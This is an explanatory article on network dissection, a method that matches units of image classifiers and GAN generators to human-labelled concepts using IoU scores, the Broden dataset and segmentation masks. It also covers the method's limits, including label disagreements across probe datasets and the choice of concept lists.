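# Network dissection: matching the units of vision models to human concepts

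## Units, concepts and the question of what a unit detects

Network dissection is a method for finding out what the small components of an image network, called units, respond to. A researcher runs many pictures through the network, notes where in each picture a unit is active, and compares those places with the places where people have marked concepts such as a lamp, grass or the colour red. If the active places match those marked for a concept well enough, the researcher names the unit after that concept. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method for networks that classify images, and *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) extended it to networks that generate them.

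Network dissection is needed because nobody specifies what each unit in a vision model should detect. Training adjusts the weights of all units together, through many small corrections that reduce the whole network's error on its task. Engineers end up with a working network but no description of what its individual units detect.

### From an image to activation maps

A digital image is a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). A convolutional network processes this grid with filters. A filter is a small block of weights, say 5 pixels high, 5 wide and 3 colours deep. The network lays the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the number underneath and adds up the products. The sum tends to be high where the patch resembles the pattern in the weights. The filter then moves along and the calculation repeats, until it has covered the whole image. Lecture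 slides from the University of Illinois write this, with x for the image, h for the filter and y for the result, as

y[k, l] = Σᵢ Σⱼ h[i − k, j − l] · x[i, j]

where k and l give the row and column of the patch. In practice a layer also adds a constant to each sum and passes it through a simple non-linear function, commonly one that replaces negative values with zero.

The output is also a grid, called the activation map, with one value for each position of the filter. In an example from UCSB course slides, a filter 5 pixels wide fits into a 64 by 64 image at 60 positions in each direction, so its activation map measures 60 by 60. Four filters produce four maps. The next layer takes the stack of four maps as its input, and its sixteen filters produce sixteen maps of 56 by 56. Many networks also shrink the maps between layers, for instance by keeping only the largest value in each small window.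 Each layer thus builds on the patterns found in the previous one, and each value in a deep layer depends on a larger part of the original image.

A unit is one channel of a convolutional layer, meaning one filter and the activation map it produces for each image. Many papers call it a "filter" or "neuron". The filter applies the same weights at every position, so a unit that responds to lamps is active on the left of its map when the lamp is on the left of the image. This makes it possible to compare a unit's activations with regions of an image. AlexNet, a 2012 network used in much of the early work, has 96, 256, 384, 384 and 256 units in its five convolutional layers, 1,376 in total. The maps of the last layer are coarse, at 13 by 13.

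### Networks that name images and networks that make them

A classifier takes an image and returns a score for each category on a fixed list. It learns from images that people have labelled. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) dissects a classifier that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, such as "ski resort" or "airfield". Its thirteen convolutional layers produce maps that get smaller and more numerous through the network, ending with 512 maps of 14 by 14.

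An image generator produces pictures rather than taking them as input. The generator in the same work turns 512 random numbers into 4-by-4 maps, then doubles the resolution stage by stage until it has a picture of 256 by 256 pixels. Engineers train it as half of a generative adversarial network, or GAN, a scheme introduced in *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014). The other half is a discriminator, a network that learns to tell real photographs from generated pictures. Training adjusts the discriminator to sort them better and the generator to produce pictures that the discriminator classifies as real. The paper compares the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to police, with each side improving because the other does. Training requires no human labels, so any relationship between the generator's units and objects such as ovens or chairs comes from the photographs alone.

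The word "detect" fits units in a classifier, which become active in response to something already in the picture, such as a lamp. It doesn't fit units in a generator, because they are active before the picture exists. Bau and colleagues found a unit in their kitchen generator that is active where lamp shades appear, and pointed out that it could not be detecting them because it is part of the calculation that draws them.

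### Masks and probe datasets

To check whether a unit detects cats, we need to know where the cats are in each image. A segmentation mask records this as a map the size of the image, with a one at every pixel that belongs to a given concept and a zero everywhere else. Concepts here are named visual categories, which can be objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials, textures or colours. Masks for different concepts can overlap. Bau and colleagues (2017) give the example of a black pixel on a cat's left front leg, which counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

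In a photograph of a black cat on a lawn, shrunk to 6 by 6 pixels, the cat covers ten of the 36 pixels, so the "cat" mask has ten ones. Nothing else in the picture is black, so the "black" mask is identical. If a unit's activation map is enlarged to the same size and the unit is strongly active at eight pixels, seven of them on the cat, its activity matches both masks fairly well, and equally so. This picture can't show whether the unit detects cats or the color black, but a picture of a white cat on a black sofa could, because the two masks would differ.

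Network dissection needs a probe dataset, a large and varied collection of images with masks on which to test the units. This is usually not the network's training set, because the training images for a scene classifier each have only one label, such as "bedroom", and no masks. The original probe dataset, Broden, covers 1,197 concepts. For each unit and concept, the method measures agreement over the whole dataset with a single score, intersection over union (IoU). A generator's images are all new, so they can't be annotated in advance. *GAN Dissection* used a separate segmentation network to draw the masks, which is convenient but can introduce that network's errors into the comparison.

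### Brain cells that respond to one person

Neuroscientists had been asking similar questions about brain cells for decades. The textbook chapter *Convolutional Neural Networks* traces the design of these networks partly to David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who found, starting in 1959, that cells in the early visual cortex of cats and monkeys respond to edges and bars at a particular angle within a small patch of the visual field. Researchers speculated about whether cells at later stages of visual processing might respond to something as specific as a familiar person. In the 1960s Jerome Lettvin proposed the "grandmother cell" and Jerzy Konorski the similar "gnostic" cell. Both ideas were hard to test until researchers could record from single cells in people, according to the review *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*.

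Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, studied eight epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus and neighbouring regions to locate the origin of their seizures. The patients first looked at about ninety pictures of celebrities, landmarks, animals and objects. The researchers noted which pictures had set off a cell, and later showed the patients three to eight different views of each of those subjects. They recorded from 993 units, where a unit is a single cell or a small cluster of cells that the electrode cannot separate. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture, and those 132 responded on average to fewer than 3% of the pictures.

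Strikingly, 51 units responded to different views of the same thing. One unit in a patient's hippocampus responded to all seven photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston alone, but barely responded to most of the other eighty pictures, including those of her with Brad Pitt. Another unit, in a different patient, responded to Halle Berry in photographs, in a drawing and in costume as Catwoman, and to her written name.

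Quian Quiroga and colleagues warned against concluding that each person has a dedicated cell. Eight of the 51 units responded to two different people or things, and the Aniston cell also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*. A session lasted half an hour, long enough to test only a tiny part of everything a patient might recognise. If so short a search finds a picture that drives a cell, other pictures would probably drive it too. Much the same warning applies to image networks. Even if a test with a limited set of pictures shows that a unit responds to lamps, it can hardly show that the unit responds to nothing else.

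In 2017 Bau and colleagues cited these recordings as a model for their own procedure of collecting known concepts, recording the responses to them and measuring the match. The two cases are alike more in procedure than in mechanism. The hippocampus serves memory, and Rey, Gori and colleagues argue in *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation* that cells in this region tend not to represent sensory features, whereas a convolutional unit's response depends only on pixels. A network is also far easier to study, because researchers can record every unit's response to as many pictures as they like, and can switch a unit off and observe the effect.

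### Object detectors without object labels

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, asked what units in image networks detect, in the form that network dissection later adopted. They compared two networks of the same AlexNet-type design. One had learned to classify objects from 1.3 million images in 1,000 categories. The other had learned to classify scenes from 2.4 million images in 205 categories, without any object labels. Scenes make a good test because people can say what they consist of; a bedroom, for example, has a bed, a lamp and walls. People are less sure which parts of a dog matter for recognising dogs, so it would be harder to tell whether a network had found them.

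The researchers got a first hint by deleting objects from photographs that the scene network classified correctly. They removed one object at a time, always the one whose loss lowered the score least, until the network got the scene wrong. What remained just before that point was close to the minimum the network needed. For bedrooms, it included the bed in 87% of cases and a window in 21%. For bookstores, it included a bookcase in 96%.

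The researchers first measured how much of an image each unit depends on. They took the images that activated a unit most, covered an 11 by 11 pixel patch, recorded how much the activation changed, and repeated this at about 5,000 positions per image. In the last convolutional layer, the region that affected a unit was about 72 pixels across, much smaller than the architecture's theoretical maximum of 195. The researchers used these measurements to cut out the relevant part of each image. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then saw the top 60 cut-outs for each unit. They described in their own words what the images had in common, marked those that did not fit, and assigned the theme to one of six groups, ranging from simple colours to whole scenes. To check that workers were paying attention, the researchers planted three images that plainly did not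 belong.

A unit's precision is the share of images that fitted its theme. Around 60% of the units in each layer exceeded the 75% threshold set by Zhou and colleagues. Units in early layers mostly responded to colours and simple elements, while units in late layers more often responded to objects and scenes. The network trained on scenes had more object units than the network trained on objects. Of the 256 units in the scene network's last convolutional layer, 15 responded to buildings, 9 to people and 6 to lamps, with each lamp unit responding to a different type of lamp. Another 115 did not detect objects.

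The number of units matched to an object correlated only loosely with how common the object is in scene photographs (0.54), and much more closely with how useful it is for telling scenes apart (0.84). So the task seems to shape which detectors appear, although a correlation across kinds of object does not prove that the network relies on any particular unit.

The human ratings rely on the sixty images that activate each unit most strongly. These images show what the unit's strongest responses have in common, but for a unit that detects lamps, they leave out every image where a lamp was present and the unit didn't respond. Zhou and colleagues partly addressed this problem with the SUN database, a set of 8,220 scene photographs with all objects outlined and no overlap with the training images. They matched the workers' phrases to SUN's categories by hand and measured how well each unit's active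 region fitted the outlines. Network dissection does much the same, but also uses the labelled images to name the concept.

*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) proposes an automatic method on the grounds that human evaluation does not scale to networks as large as ResNet, a family of designs with up to 152 layers. At 60 images per unit, one worker would have to look at more than 82,000 cut-outs to cover the convolutional layers of a single AlexNet, and the work would have to be repeated for each newly trained network. The paper compares more than two dozen networks. Human judgements also vary. When a second group of raters judged descriptions that earlier raters had written for AlexNet's interpretable units, they accepted 91% in the last convolutional layer but only 76% in the second, where textures and colours are harder to put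 into words.

### Three questions about one unit

If dissection names a unit "tree", the name could stand for any of three claims. Anyone who uses it should know which one they mean, because each claim needs different evidence.

Comparing a unit's activity with masks of trees directly measures how much the two coincide, within the limits of the probe dataset. In 2020, Bau and colleagues found a unit in a generator of kitchen images whose activity tended to coincide with windows. From its peak activation alone, they could predict with 78.2% accuracy whether a picture would contain a large window, but the generator often drew large windows while the unit was inactive.

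A unit may not carry its concept alone. Windows still appear without the window unit, which suggests that other units can draw them too. Units often share a concept in this way. In one layer of a generator of dining rooms, 31 of 512 units match tables or parts of tables. A concept may also be represented by a weighted mixture of units, none of which matches it well separately. Bau and colleagues expected this in 2017 but scored single units anyway, because they wanted to know to what extent a network gives each concept its own unit. Earlier work had raised a more radical doubt by finding that random mixtures of units looked just as meaningful as the units themselves.

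A close match between a unit's mask and a concept's mask does not show that the network uses the unit. A unit in a classifier could match trees closely while the later layers give its output almost no weight, and a unit in a generator can be active wherever trees appear without causing them. Testing whether the network uses a unit requires intervening on it. Ablation forces the unit to zero to see what changes in the output, while insertion forces it to a high value at chosen positions to see what appears there. A unit that matches nothing on the list of concepts, and so has no name, may still be essential to the network.

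## Scoring a unit against labelled concepts

Network dissection uses a single number to score how well a unit matches a concept. Bau and colleagues treat each unit as if it were designed to outline one concept in photographs, and compare its outlines with the labelled ones. This takes no further training. The researchers run the probe images through the trained network once, record the activations and calculate the scores from them.

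### From activation maps to a label

The 2017 procedure starts by collecting activation maps. Each of the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer produces a 13 by 13 map for each of Broden's 63,305 images, or about 10.7 million activation values per unit.

The researchers then decide which of these values count as active. A fixed level would not work, because units can operate on different scales: a value of 20 might be ordinary for one unit and higher than another ever reaches. So each unit k gets its own activation threshold T_k, the level that its activation a_k exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the whole dataset:

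P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005

For a unit in AlexNet's last layer, about 53,000 of the 10.7 million values are above the threshold. Every unit has the same share of active positions, even one that doesn't respond to anything a person could name.

The maps are still too coarse to compare with segmentation masks. AlexNet takes images of 227 by 227 pixels, so a 13 by 13 map has one value for roughly every 17 pixels in each direction. The researchers place each value at the centre of the image region it depends on, then fill in the pixels between by bilinear interpolation, which takes a weighted average of the four nearest values. The enlarged map shows smooth blobs, too coarse to trace the thin stem of a floor lamp. The enlargement method also affects the scores slightly. CSAILVision's *NetDissect Lite*, a later and much faster version of the code, uses a different function to enlarge the maps, and its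 developers warn that the results differ slightly from the original ones.

Cutting the enlarged map at the activation threshold turns it into a binary mask M_k(x), with a one at every pixel of image x where the unit reaches T_k and a zero elsewhere. It now has the same form as L_c(x), the mask for concept c in that image. The score is

IoU(k, c) = Σ |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

The bars stand for a count of pixels. The numerator is the number of pixels in both masks, and the denominator is the number in at least one, each summed over images. The score is 0 if the masks never overlap and 1 if they are identical.

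The researchers add up the pixels from all the images and then divide once, so no image gets its own score. A unit's score for "lamp" falls if the unit is active in a picture without a lamp, because the active pixels are added to the denominator. It also falls if the unit stays inactive in a picture with a lamp, because the lamp's pixels are added to the denominator too.

Scoring the 256 units of one AlexNet layer against Broden's 1,197 concepts produces 306,432 scores. The researchers keep only the highest-scoring concept for each unit, even if several pass the detector cutoff of 0.04. If the top score exceeds the cutoff, the unit counts as a detector of that concept. The code that Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) released also saves each unit's best match in each category, so readers can often look up the second-best concept.

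### A worked score

Suppose the dataset had 10,000 positions. The activation threshold would then leave a unit active at 50 of them. If lamps cover 40 positions and the unit is active at 20 of those, the two masks together cover 50 + 40 − 20 = 70 positions, so the IoU is 20/70, or about 0.29.

IoU leaves out the positions where both masks are empty. A simpler score, the share of positions where the two masks agree, would include them. In this example the masks agree at 9,950 of the 10,000 positions, or 99.5%, almost all of them places where there is no lamp and the unit is inactive. A unit that was active at 50 positions, none of them on a lamp, would still score 99.1%. IoU separates the two units clearly, at 0.29 and 0.

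An IoU of 0.29 is far above chance. If the unit's 50 active positions were scattered at random, an average of 0.2 of them would fall on lamps, for an IoU of about 0.002. The detector cutoff of 0.04 is about 18 times higher than that, but still lenient. In this example, a unit counts as a lamp detector if just four of its 50 active positions fall on lamps, since 4/86 is 0.047. Bau and colleagues report that changing the cutoff changes the number of detectors in every network but leaves the ranking of the networks stable.

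In real networks, the highest scores are about 0.29. The project page by Bau and colleagues shows thirty selected units from three networks trained on scenes, with labels such as "dog" and "airplane". Their scores range from 0.058 to 0.293, and the lowest- and highest-scoring units are both train detectors. MIT CSAIL's results page for the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet, *102/256 units covering 64 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*, shows more typical scores. Six units in that layer are labelled "grass", with scores from 0.04 to 0.13. Five are labelled "tree", and none of them scores above 0.06. A reader who sees only the label therefore cannot tell whether the match is fairly close or barely passes the threshold.

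### How Broden came together

Bau and colleagues built the Broden dataset (short for "broadly and densely labelled") by merging five existing datasets and adding their own colour labels. They wanted to use the same images to test units in early layers, which might respond to colours, and units in late layers, which might respond to whole objects.

| Category | Concepts | Source | Average images per concept | Example |
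|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | ADE | 38 | street |
| Object | 584 | ADE, Pascal-Context | 491 | flower |
| Part | 234 | ADE, Pascal-Part | 854 | headboard |
| Material | 32 | OpenSurfaces | 1,703 | metal |
| Texture | 47 | Describable Textures Dataset | 140 | swirly |
| Colour | 11 | computed from the pixels | 59,250 | pink |

The six counts add up to 1,376, although Broden has only 1,197 concepts. The difference probably arises because the code treats a word that occurs in several categories as one label and assigns it to the category in which it covers the most area. A word like "door", which can be an object in one image and part of a car in another, would then count once in the total and twice in the table.

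The source datasets label most objects, parts and materials pixel by pixel. But scene and texture labels apply to an entire image, so the mask for "street" covers every pixel of a street photograph, including the sky. A unit therefore has to be active over much of the image to match a scene or texture well.

Bau and colleagues labelled the colours automatically. They used earlier research that had estimated, from pictures on Google Images, how likely people are to use each of eleven common English colour names for a given mixture of red, green and blue. Their code divides the range of red, green and blue values into 32 steps each, making 32,768 possible mixtures, and assigns each pixel the most likely name for its mixture.

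To merge the datasets, Bau and colleagues joined labels that share a synonym, because they wanted each concept to correspond to an English word. In the code, "aeroplane" becomes "airplane", "shrub" becomes "bush" and "spigot" becomes "faucet". They also dropped distinctions of position, so "left arm" and "right arm" both count as "arm". Some synonyms were too general. One source lists "machine" as another word for a car, and joining labels through that synonym would group cars with other machines. The researchers therefore listed 29 such cases by hand, including "pot" for a flowerpot and "throne" for a toilet, and blocked them. Finally, they removed every concept with fewer than ten images.

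The choice of labels affects the scores. If shrubs and bushes share a single label, a unit that is active on both can match the whole concept. If they have separate labels, the unit would match each less well, because its activity on the other would count as an error. The list of concepts also limits what the method can find, since a unit that responds perfectly to something missing from the Broden dataset will get a low score or a misleading name.

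### Why only some images count

Each of the five datasets came with its own kind of label, and merging them did not add the labels that were missing. A photograph from the texture dataset has a texture label and colour names, but nobody outlined the objects in it. A kitchen photograph from ADE has outlined objects but no texture labels, even if the floor is chequered.

Bau and colleagues compute each IoU score only over images that have at least one label from the concept's category. For "chequered" those are the images with a texture label, and for "lamp" those with a labelled object. This rule keeps missing labels from lowering a unit's score. Suppose a unit responds only to chequered patterns. It will correctly be active on the chequered kitchen floor, but if the sums in the IoU formula ran over all of Broden, the floor's pixels would count as false alarms because they have no texture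 label. The same would happen with chequered tablecloths and shirts in the photographs of scenes and objects. For colours, the rule excludes hardly any images.

The rule applies to whole images, so it cannot correct for missing labels within an image. If someone outlined the table and chairs in a photograph but overlooked the lamp, a lamp unit still loses points for being active on the lamp. According to a comment in the code, Bau and colleagues considered ignoring all pixels that have no label in the relevant category, but this did not work very well and they left it out.

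The activation threshold is computed from all the images, but each score uses only some of them. If a tenth of the images had texture labels and a unit was active only in those, it would be active at 5% of their positions instead of 0.5%. It would not be active at all in the remaining images, which determine its score for most objects. A unit's best texture score and best object score can therefore come from different images with very different amounts of activity, yet the procedure compares the two scores directly to pick the unit's label.

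### Do people agree with the labels?

A high IoU means that a unit's mask overlaps a concept's mask. To find out whether the resulting label also makes sense to people, Bau and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge the labels for an AlexNet trained to classify scenes.

The researchers took their human standard for comparison from the earlier study of object detectors in scene networks. According to Zhou and colleagues, three people had independently described each unit in a short phrase and stated how confident they were. The researchers used the most common phrase when the writers agreed, and otherwise the one with the highest confidence. Other raters then checked whether the phrase was valid, and the unit counted as interpretable if it was.

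In the main test, raters saw fifteen images with the unit's most active regions highlighted and answered yes or no to whether a given word or phrase described most of those regions. Some phrases came from the human writers and others from network dissection. The researchers mixed them at random and did not tell the raters where each one came from.

| Layer | Interpretable units | Human phrases accepted | Network dissection labels accepted |
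|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The method does best in the last layer, conv5, where raters accepted 71% of its labels and 91% of the human ones. It does poorly in the first layer, where they accepted 37% of its labels and 82% of the human ones. Bau and colleagues attribute this to Broden, whose 11 colours and 47 textures are enough to describe only a minority of the units there. The human writers could use any phrase.

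The quality of the method's labels varies by type of unit. Of the 194 interpretable units in conv5, 114 respond to objects, and raters accepted 75% of the method's labels for them, compared with 90% of the human phrases. For the 23 texture units, the gap is much larger, at 39% against 96%. For the 21 scene units, the method did slightly better than the human phrases, at 86% against 81%, though with so few units this could easily be chance. In this last layer, an object label such as "car" is therefore more reliable than a texture label such as "chequered".

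Some of the disagreement may come from describing the same thing in two ways. People described one unit in conv4 as responding to windows, and the method labelled it "chequered". For another, people wrote "horizontal lines" and the method chose "crosswalk". A grid of windows is roughly a chequered pattern, and a crosswalk consists of parallel stripes. It's hard to tell from a handful of pictures which description is better. Deciding would take images that fit only one description, such as a chessboard or a building with a single window.

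The 71% applies only to units that people had already managed to describe. It amounts to about 138 units, or 54% of the layer. The figures exclude the 62 units that people could not describe, so they cannot show how often the method confidently names a unit in which people see no common theme. Raters also judged the labels on only the fifteen strongest images, whereas the IoU includes every image where the unit passes its activation threshold. A label might fit those fifteen images well and the rest badly.

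### The 2020 revision: masks from another network

The original procedure depends on images that people have outlined by hand, which ties it to the few datasets that have such outlines. In 2020, Bau and colleagues replaced the human masks with those of a segmentation network, a separate model that takes any image and predicts which pixels belong to which concept. It had learned to do this from ADE20K, a version of the scene dataset that also went into Broden. Given an image x and a position p, the segmentation network returns s_c(x, p), which is 1 if it finds concept c at that position and 0 if it does not. With a_u for the activation of unit u and t_u for its activation threshold, the score becomes

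IoU(u, c) = P[s_c(x, p) = 1 and a_u(x, p) > t_u] / P[s_c(x, p) = 1 or a_u(x, p) > t_u]

Here P is the share of all positions in all images for which the condition holds. This is the old formula in different notation, since dividing both pixel counts by the same total leaves their ratio unchanged. The calculation is no longer restricted to images with the right kind of label, because the segmentation network checks every image for every concept. The researchers also loosened the activation threshold to let through the top 1% of positions, twice as many as before, but kept 0.04 as the detector cutoff.

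The list of concepts grew from 1,197 to 1,825, but this overstates the gain because most of the entries are halves of objects. To find units that specialise in one side of an object, the researchers drew a box around each object and defined its top, bottom, left and right halves as four extra concepts. For 335 object classes, that makes 1,340 of the list's 1,452 object parts, which leaves only about 112 ordinary parts, such as a headboard. The list has fewer object classes than Broden, which had 584, and it includes 25 materials and 11 colours but no textures or scenes. A label like "top half of a tree" can be informative, but the added halves give a unit many more chances to match some concept.

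The main advantage is that the researchers can choose their images freely, whereas in 2017 they had to use images that came with masks. They dissected a scene classifier with the 36,500 held-out validation photographs from the same collection as its training images. The same approach works for generated images.

However, the masks now contain the segmentation network's mistakes. Its average IoU is 54.2% for materials, but only 28.8% for parts and 23.4% for objects. For a typical object class, then, the pixels it labels correctly make up less than a quarter of all the pixels that either it or the correct mask assigns to the class. The average weights all classes equally, so the masks are probably much better for common objects, such as walls and beds, and worse for rare ones.

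Such errors can raise or lower a unit's score. In the lamp example, suppose the segmentation network finds only 20 of the 40 lamp positions. If the unit is active at ten of these, its IoU falls from 0.29 to 10/60, or 0.17. If instead both networks respond to lit lamps and miss unlit ones, so that the 20 positions are exactly the lamp positions where the unit is active, the score rises to 20/50, or 0.40, even though the mask has become worse. The first kind of error hides real detectors, but the second is more worrying because it makes a failure shared by both networks look like confirmation.

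The 23.4% is also a rough benchmark for the units. The segmentation network was trained on correct outlines specifically to outline objects, and it reaches 0.23 on average. A single unit that reaches 0.2 for dogs without being trained to outline anything is therefore doing surprisingly well. The comparison is only rough because the two figures come from different images and different lists of concepts.

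Bau and colleagues checked one unit's label without relying on the segmentation network. Unit 150 in the last convolutional layer of their scene classifier matches airplanes with an IoU of only 0.09. They tested it on ImageNet, a collection of photographs that people have sorted by the object shown and that the classifier was not trained on. They predicted "airplane" whenever the unit's highest activation in an image exceeded a fixed level. This rule separated airliners and warplanes from the other object classes with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. The unit is evidently much better at detecting whether an airplane is present than at matching its outline, and IoU measures only the outline.

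## Choosing the probe images and the list of concepts

Network dissection can only name units using its list of concepts, so a unit that responds to something missing from Broden will score badly, as Bau and colleagues acknowledged in 2017. A low score can therefore mean either that a unit responds to nothing a person could name or that Broden has no label for what it responds to.

We know the correct names of output units, so we can use them to get an idea of how many words are missing from the concept list. A scene classifier has one output unit per scene, so the right label for the bathroom unit is "bathroom". Oikarinen and Weng (2022) found in *CLIP-Dissect* that Broden contains the exact names of only 267 of one network's 365 scenes. Network dissection cannot give the other 98 units their correct names, however well those units work. They did not calculate network dissection's accuracy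 for a classifier trained on the 1,000 object categories of ImageNet, because Broden lacks the category names.

### One network, two datasets

The choice of probe images matters as much as the choice of concepts. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) dissected the same scene-classifying ResNet-18 twice, once with 19,733 images from ADE20K and once with 10,103 images from Pascal. Both collections are parts of Broden. In the last layer before the output, 123 units passed the detector cutoff of 0.04 with both datasets, but about half of them received very different labels from the two. Ramaswamy and colleagues report 60 such units in the main text and 69 in the appendix, where they list each unit.

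| Unit | Label from ADE20K | IoU in ADE20K | IoU in Pascal | Label from Pascal | IoU in Pascal | IoU in ADE20K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 239 | pool table | 0.069 | 0.000 | horse | 0.171 | 0.011 |
| 384 | washer | 0.043 | 0.000 | bicycle | 0.201 | 0.018 |
| 446 | pool table | 0.193 | 0.006 | TV | 0.086 | 0.000 |

Seven units in the layer are pool table detectors with ADE20K, but with Pascal they detect airplanes, ceilings, horses, food, birds, motorbikes and TVs.

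Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images but only 0.5% of ADE20K's. Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, with little of the room around them, while ADE20K's show whole bedrooms. The activation threshold worsens the effect of such differences because it leaves every unit active at 0.5% of positions, whatever the images contain. If a dataset has no pool tables, a pool table unit will still be active on whatever else activates it most, and the method will search for a concept that matches those regions.

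Unit 384 may respond to a concept that neither dataset labels. Washing machines have round doors and bicycles have round wheels, so the concept might be large circles. This is only a guess, but it would explain both labels better than assuming that the unit detects washing machines or bicycles.

Ramaswamy and colleagues concluded that the disagreement is not explained by polysemantic units, which respond to several unrelated concepts. A unit that responds to both pool tables and horses could correctly be named for pool tables using a dataset full of indoor scenes and for horses using one full of animals. To test this explanation, they scored each of the 69 units on the label it had received from the other dataset. If unit 239 responds to horses as well as pool tables, it should also match the horses in ADE20K, but its score there was only 0.011. Only 7 of the 69 units passed 0.04 for both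 concepts within one dataset.

The test probably cannot show this, partly because the datasets use different names for the same object. ADE20K has the label "autobus" where Pascal has "bus". Nine of the 69 units are bus detectors according to Pascal, and all nine score exactly zero for "bus" in ADE20K, probably because ADE20K has no label of that name. Eleven more units show the same pattern for "airplane" or "TV monitor". For these twenty units, the zeros are not evidence of what the units respond to.

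Rare concepts cause a second problem. Suppose horses cover 0.01% of a dataset's pixels and a unit is active on every one of them. Its active area is still 0.5% of the dataset, so its IoU for horses cannot exceed 0.01/0.5, or 0.02. A concept has to cover more than 0.02% of the pixels before any unit can reach the cutoff of 0.04. Dogs in ADE20K would be at this limit if they filled an average of 4% of the images in which they appear. A polysemantic unit would therefore fail the test wherever its second concept is rare, which is when the two datasets would disagree about its name.

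So it remains unclear how many of the units are polysemantic. Either way, the labels can mislead people who use them, since someone who read "pool table" would not expect unit 239 to be active on horses. Using Broden hides such conflicts, because it pools the two collections and the procedure then keeps only the best-scoring name.

Methods that aren't limited to single units have the same weakness. TCAV, for example, represents a concept as a direction in a layer, which is a set of weights over all the layer's units. Ramaswamy and colleagues computed these directions for 32 concepts that are fairly common in both datasets. The directions predicted their concepts well within each dataset, but the ADE20K and Pascal directions for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Two random directions in a layer of 512 units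 typically have a similarity within about 0.04 of zero, so the two directions for a concept such as "sofa" or "rock" are almost unrelated.

### Concepts that are harder to learn than the scene

People often use concept labels to explain a network's decisions, for example by saying that it classified a picture as a bathroom because the picture contains a toilet and a bathtub. This assumes that the network recognises the toilet and bathtub first and uses them to identify the room, which is implausible if toilets and bathtubs are harder to recognise than bathrooms.

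Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how well a linear model could predict whether each Broden concept was present in an image, using the features of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. They scored the predictions by average precision, which is high if the model ranks images with the concept above images without it, and normalised the scores so that rare and common concepts could be compared fairly. The median was 7.6% for Broden's concepts and 37.5% for the 365 scenes that people use these concepts to explain. The gap was larger in a dataset of bird photographs, with scores of 2.3% for the labelled concepts and 65.9% for the species.

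They also looked at which concepts one method, interpretable basis decomposition, used to explain ten randomly chosen scenes. For "bathroom", which scored 43.3%, the five most important concepts were toilet (39.9%), shower (18.8%), countertop (12.6%), bathtub (11.1%) and screen door (9.6%), all harder than the bathroom itself. Each of the ten scenes had at least one concept among its top five that was harder than the scene.

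The comparison is somewhat biased against the concepts, because the scene scores come from a network trained specifically to recognise scenes, whereas each concept had only a linear model and in some cases little more than ten positive examples. A concept can look hard to learn because the dataset has few pictures of it. Even so, a low score is a good reason for suspicion. If screen doors are that hard to recognise, a unit or an explanation that seems to involve screen doors may depend on something that often appears near them. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using only concepts that are easier to learn than the class they explain, and they regard this as a necessary but not sufficient condition for a correct explanation.

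Long lists of concepts are also a problem for readers. In the same work, 125 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk tried to predict which of four scenes a network had chosen for a photograph. Most of them received an explanation that used a weighted sum, in which each concept present in the photograph adds to or subtracts from a scene's score. They ticked the concepts they could see, and the interface calculated the scores. A comparison group saw only example images for each scene.

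| Explanation | Concepts in the image that people recognised | Median time per image | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example images | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

People overlooked more concepts as the list grew, and the concepts barely helped them predict the network's choice. Individual results varied a lot, with standard deviations of 22 to 30 percentage points, so the lead of about four points over example images means little. When asked how many concepts they would like, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32, and only 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues take 32 as a rough upper limit, since they did not test recognition with longer lists. The limit applies to the concepts in a single explanation. A dissection with 1,197 candidate concepts still gives each unit one name, but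 explaining a decision by listing the labels of all the active units will soon exceed the limit.

### Tumours and the visual cortex

A network that analyses medical scans needs to be tested on scans rather than everyday photographs. In *Demystifying Brain Tumor Segmentation Networks*, Natekar, Kori and Krishnamurthi (2020) dissected three networks that outline brain tumours in MRI scans, and used the scans as the probe dataset. These came with outlines of the tumour and its parts but not of healthy tissue. The researchers could therefore calculate an IoU for concepts such as the tumour core, but had to identify any other concept by eye.

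Natekar and colleagues report units that match the whole tumour, the swelling around it, and the white and grey matter of the brain. The tumour units are the least surprising, because the networks had learned to outline tumours. The unit that picks out white and grey matter is more interesting, because nobody had labelled these tissues for the network, but this match was judged only by eye. The tumour scores are probably higher than the standard procedure would give, because they set the activation threshold at the top 1%, which gave the best results, and kept only the largest connected active area in each scan.

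Khosla and Wehbe (2026), in *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity*, used network dissection to study the human brain indirectly. They trained networks to predict, from a photograph, the activity recorded by brain scans in four regions of the visual cortex. Each voxel, a small block of tissue in the scan, became one unit, and they dissected these units with labelled photographs that the people in the scanner had never seen. In the model of the fusiform face area, a region known for its response to faces, the best match was "head", with a median IoU of 0.125. The dataset has no label for faces, so "head" was the closest available. Readers can easily correct this label because decades of research have established what the region responds to, but they wouldn't know that the concept list lacked a better word if the network were unfamiliar.

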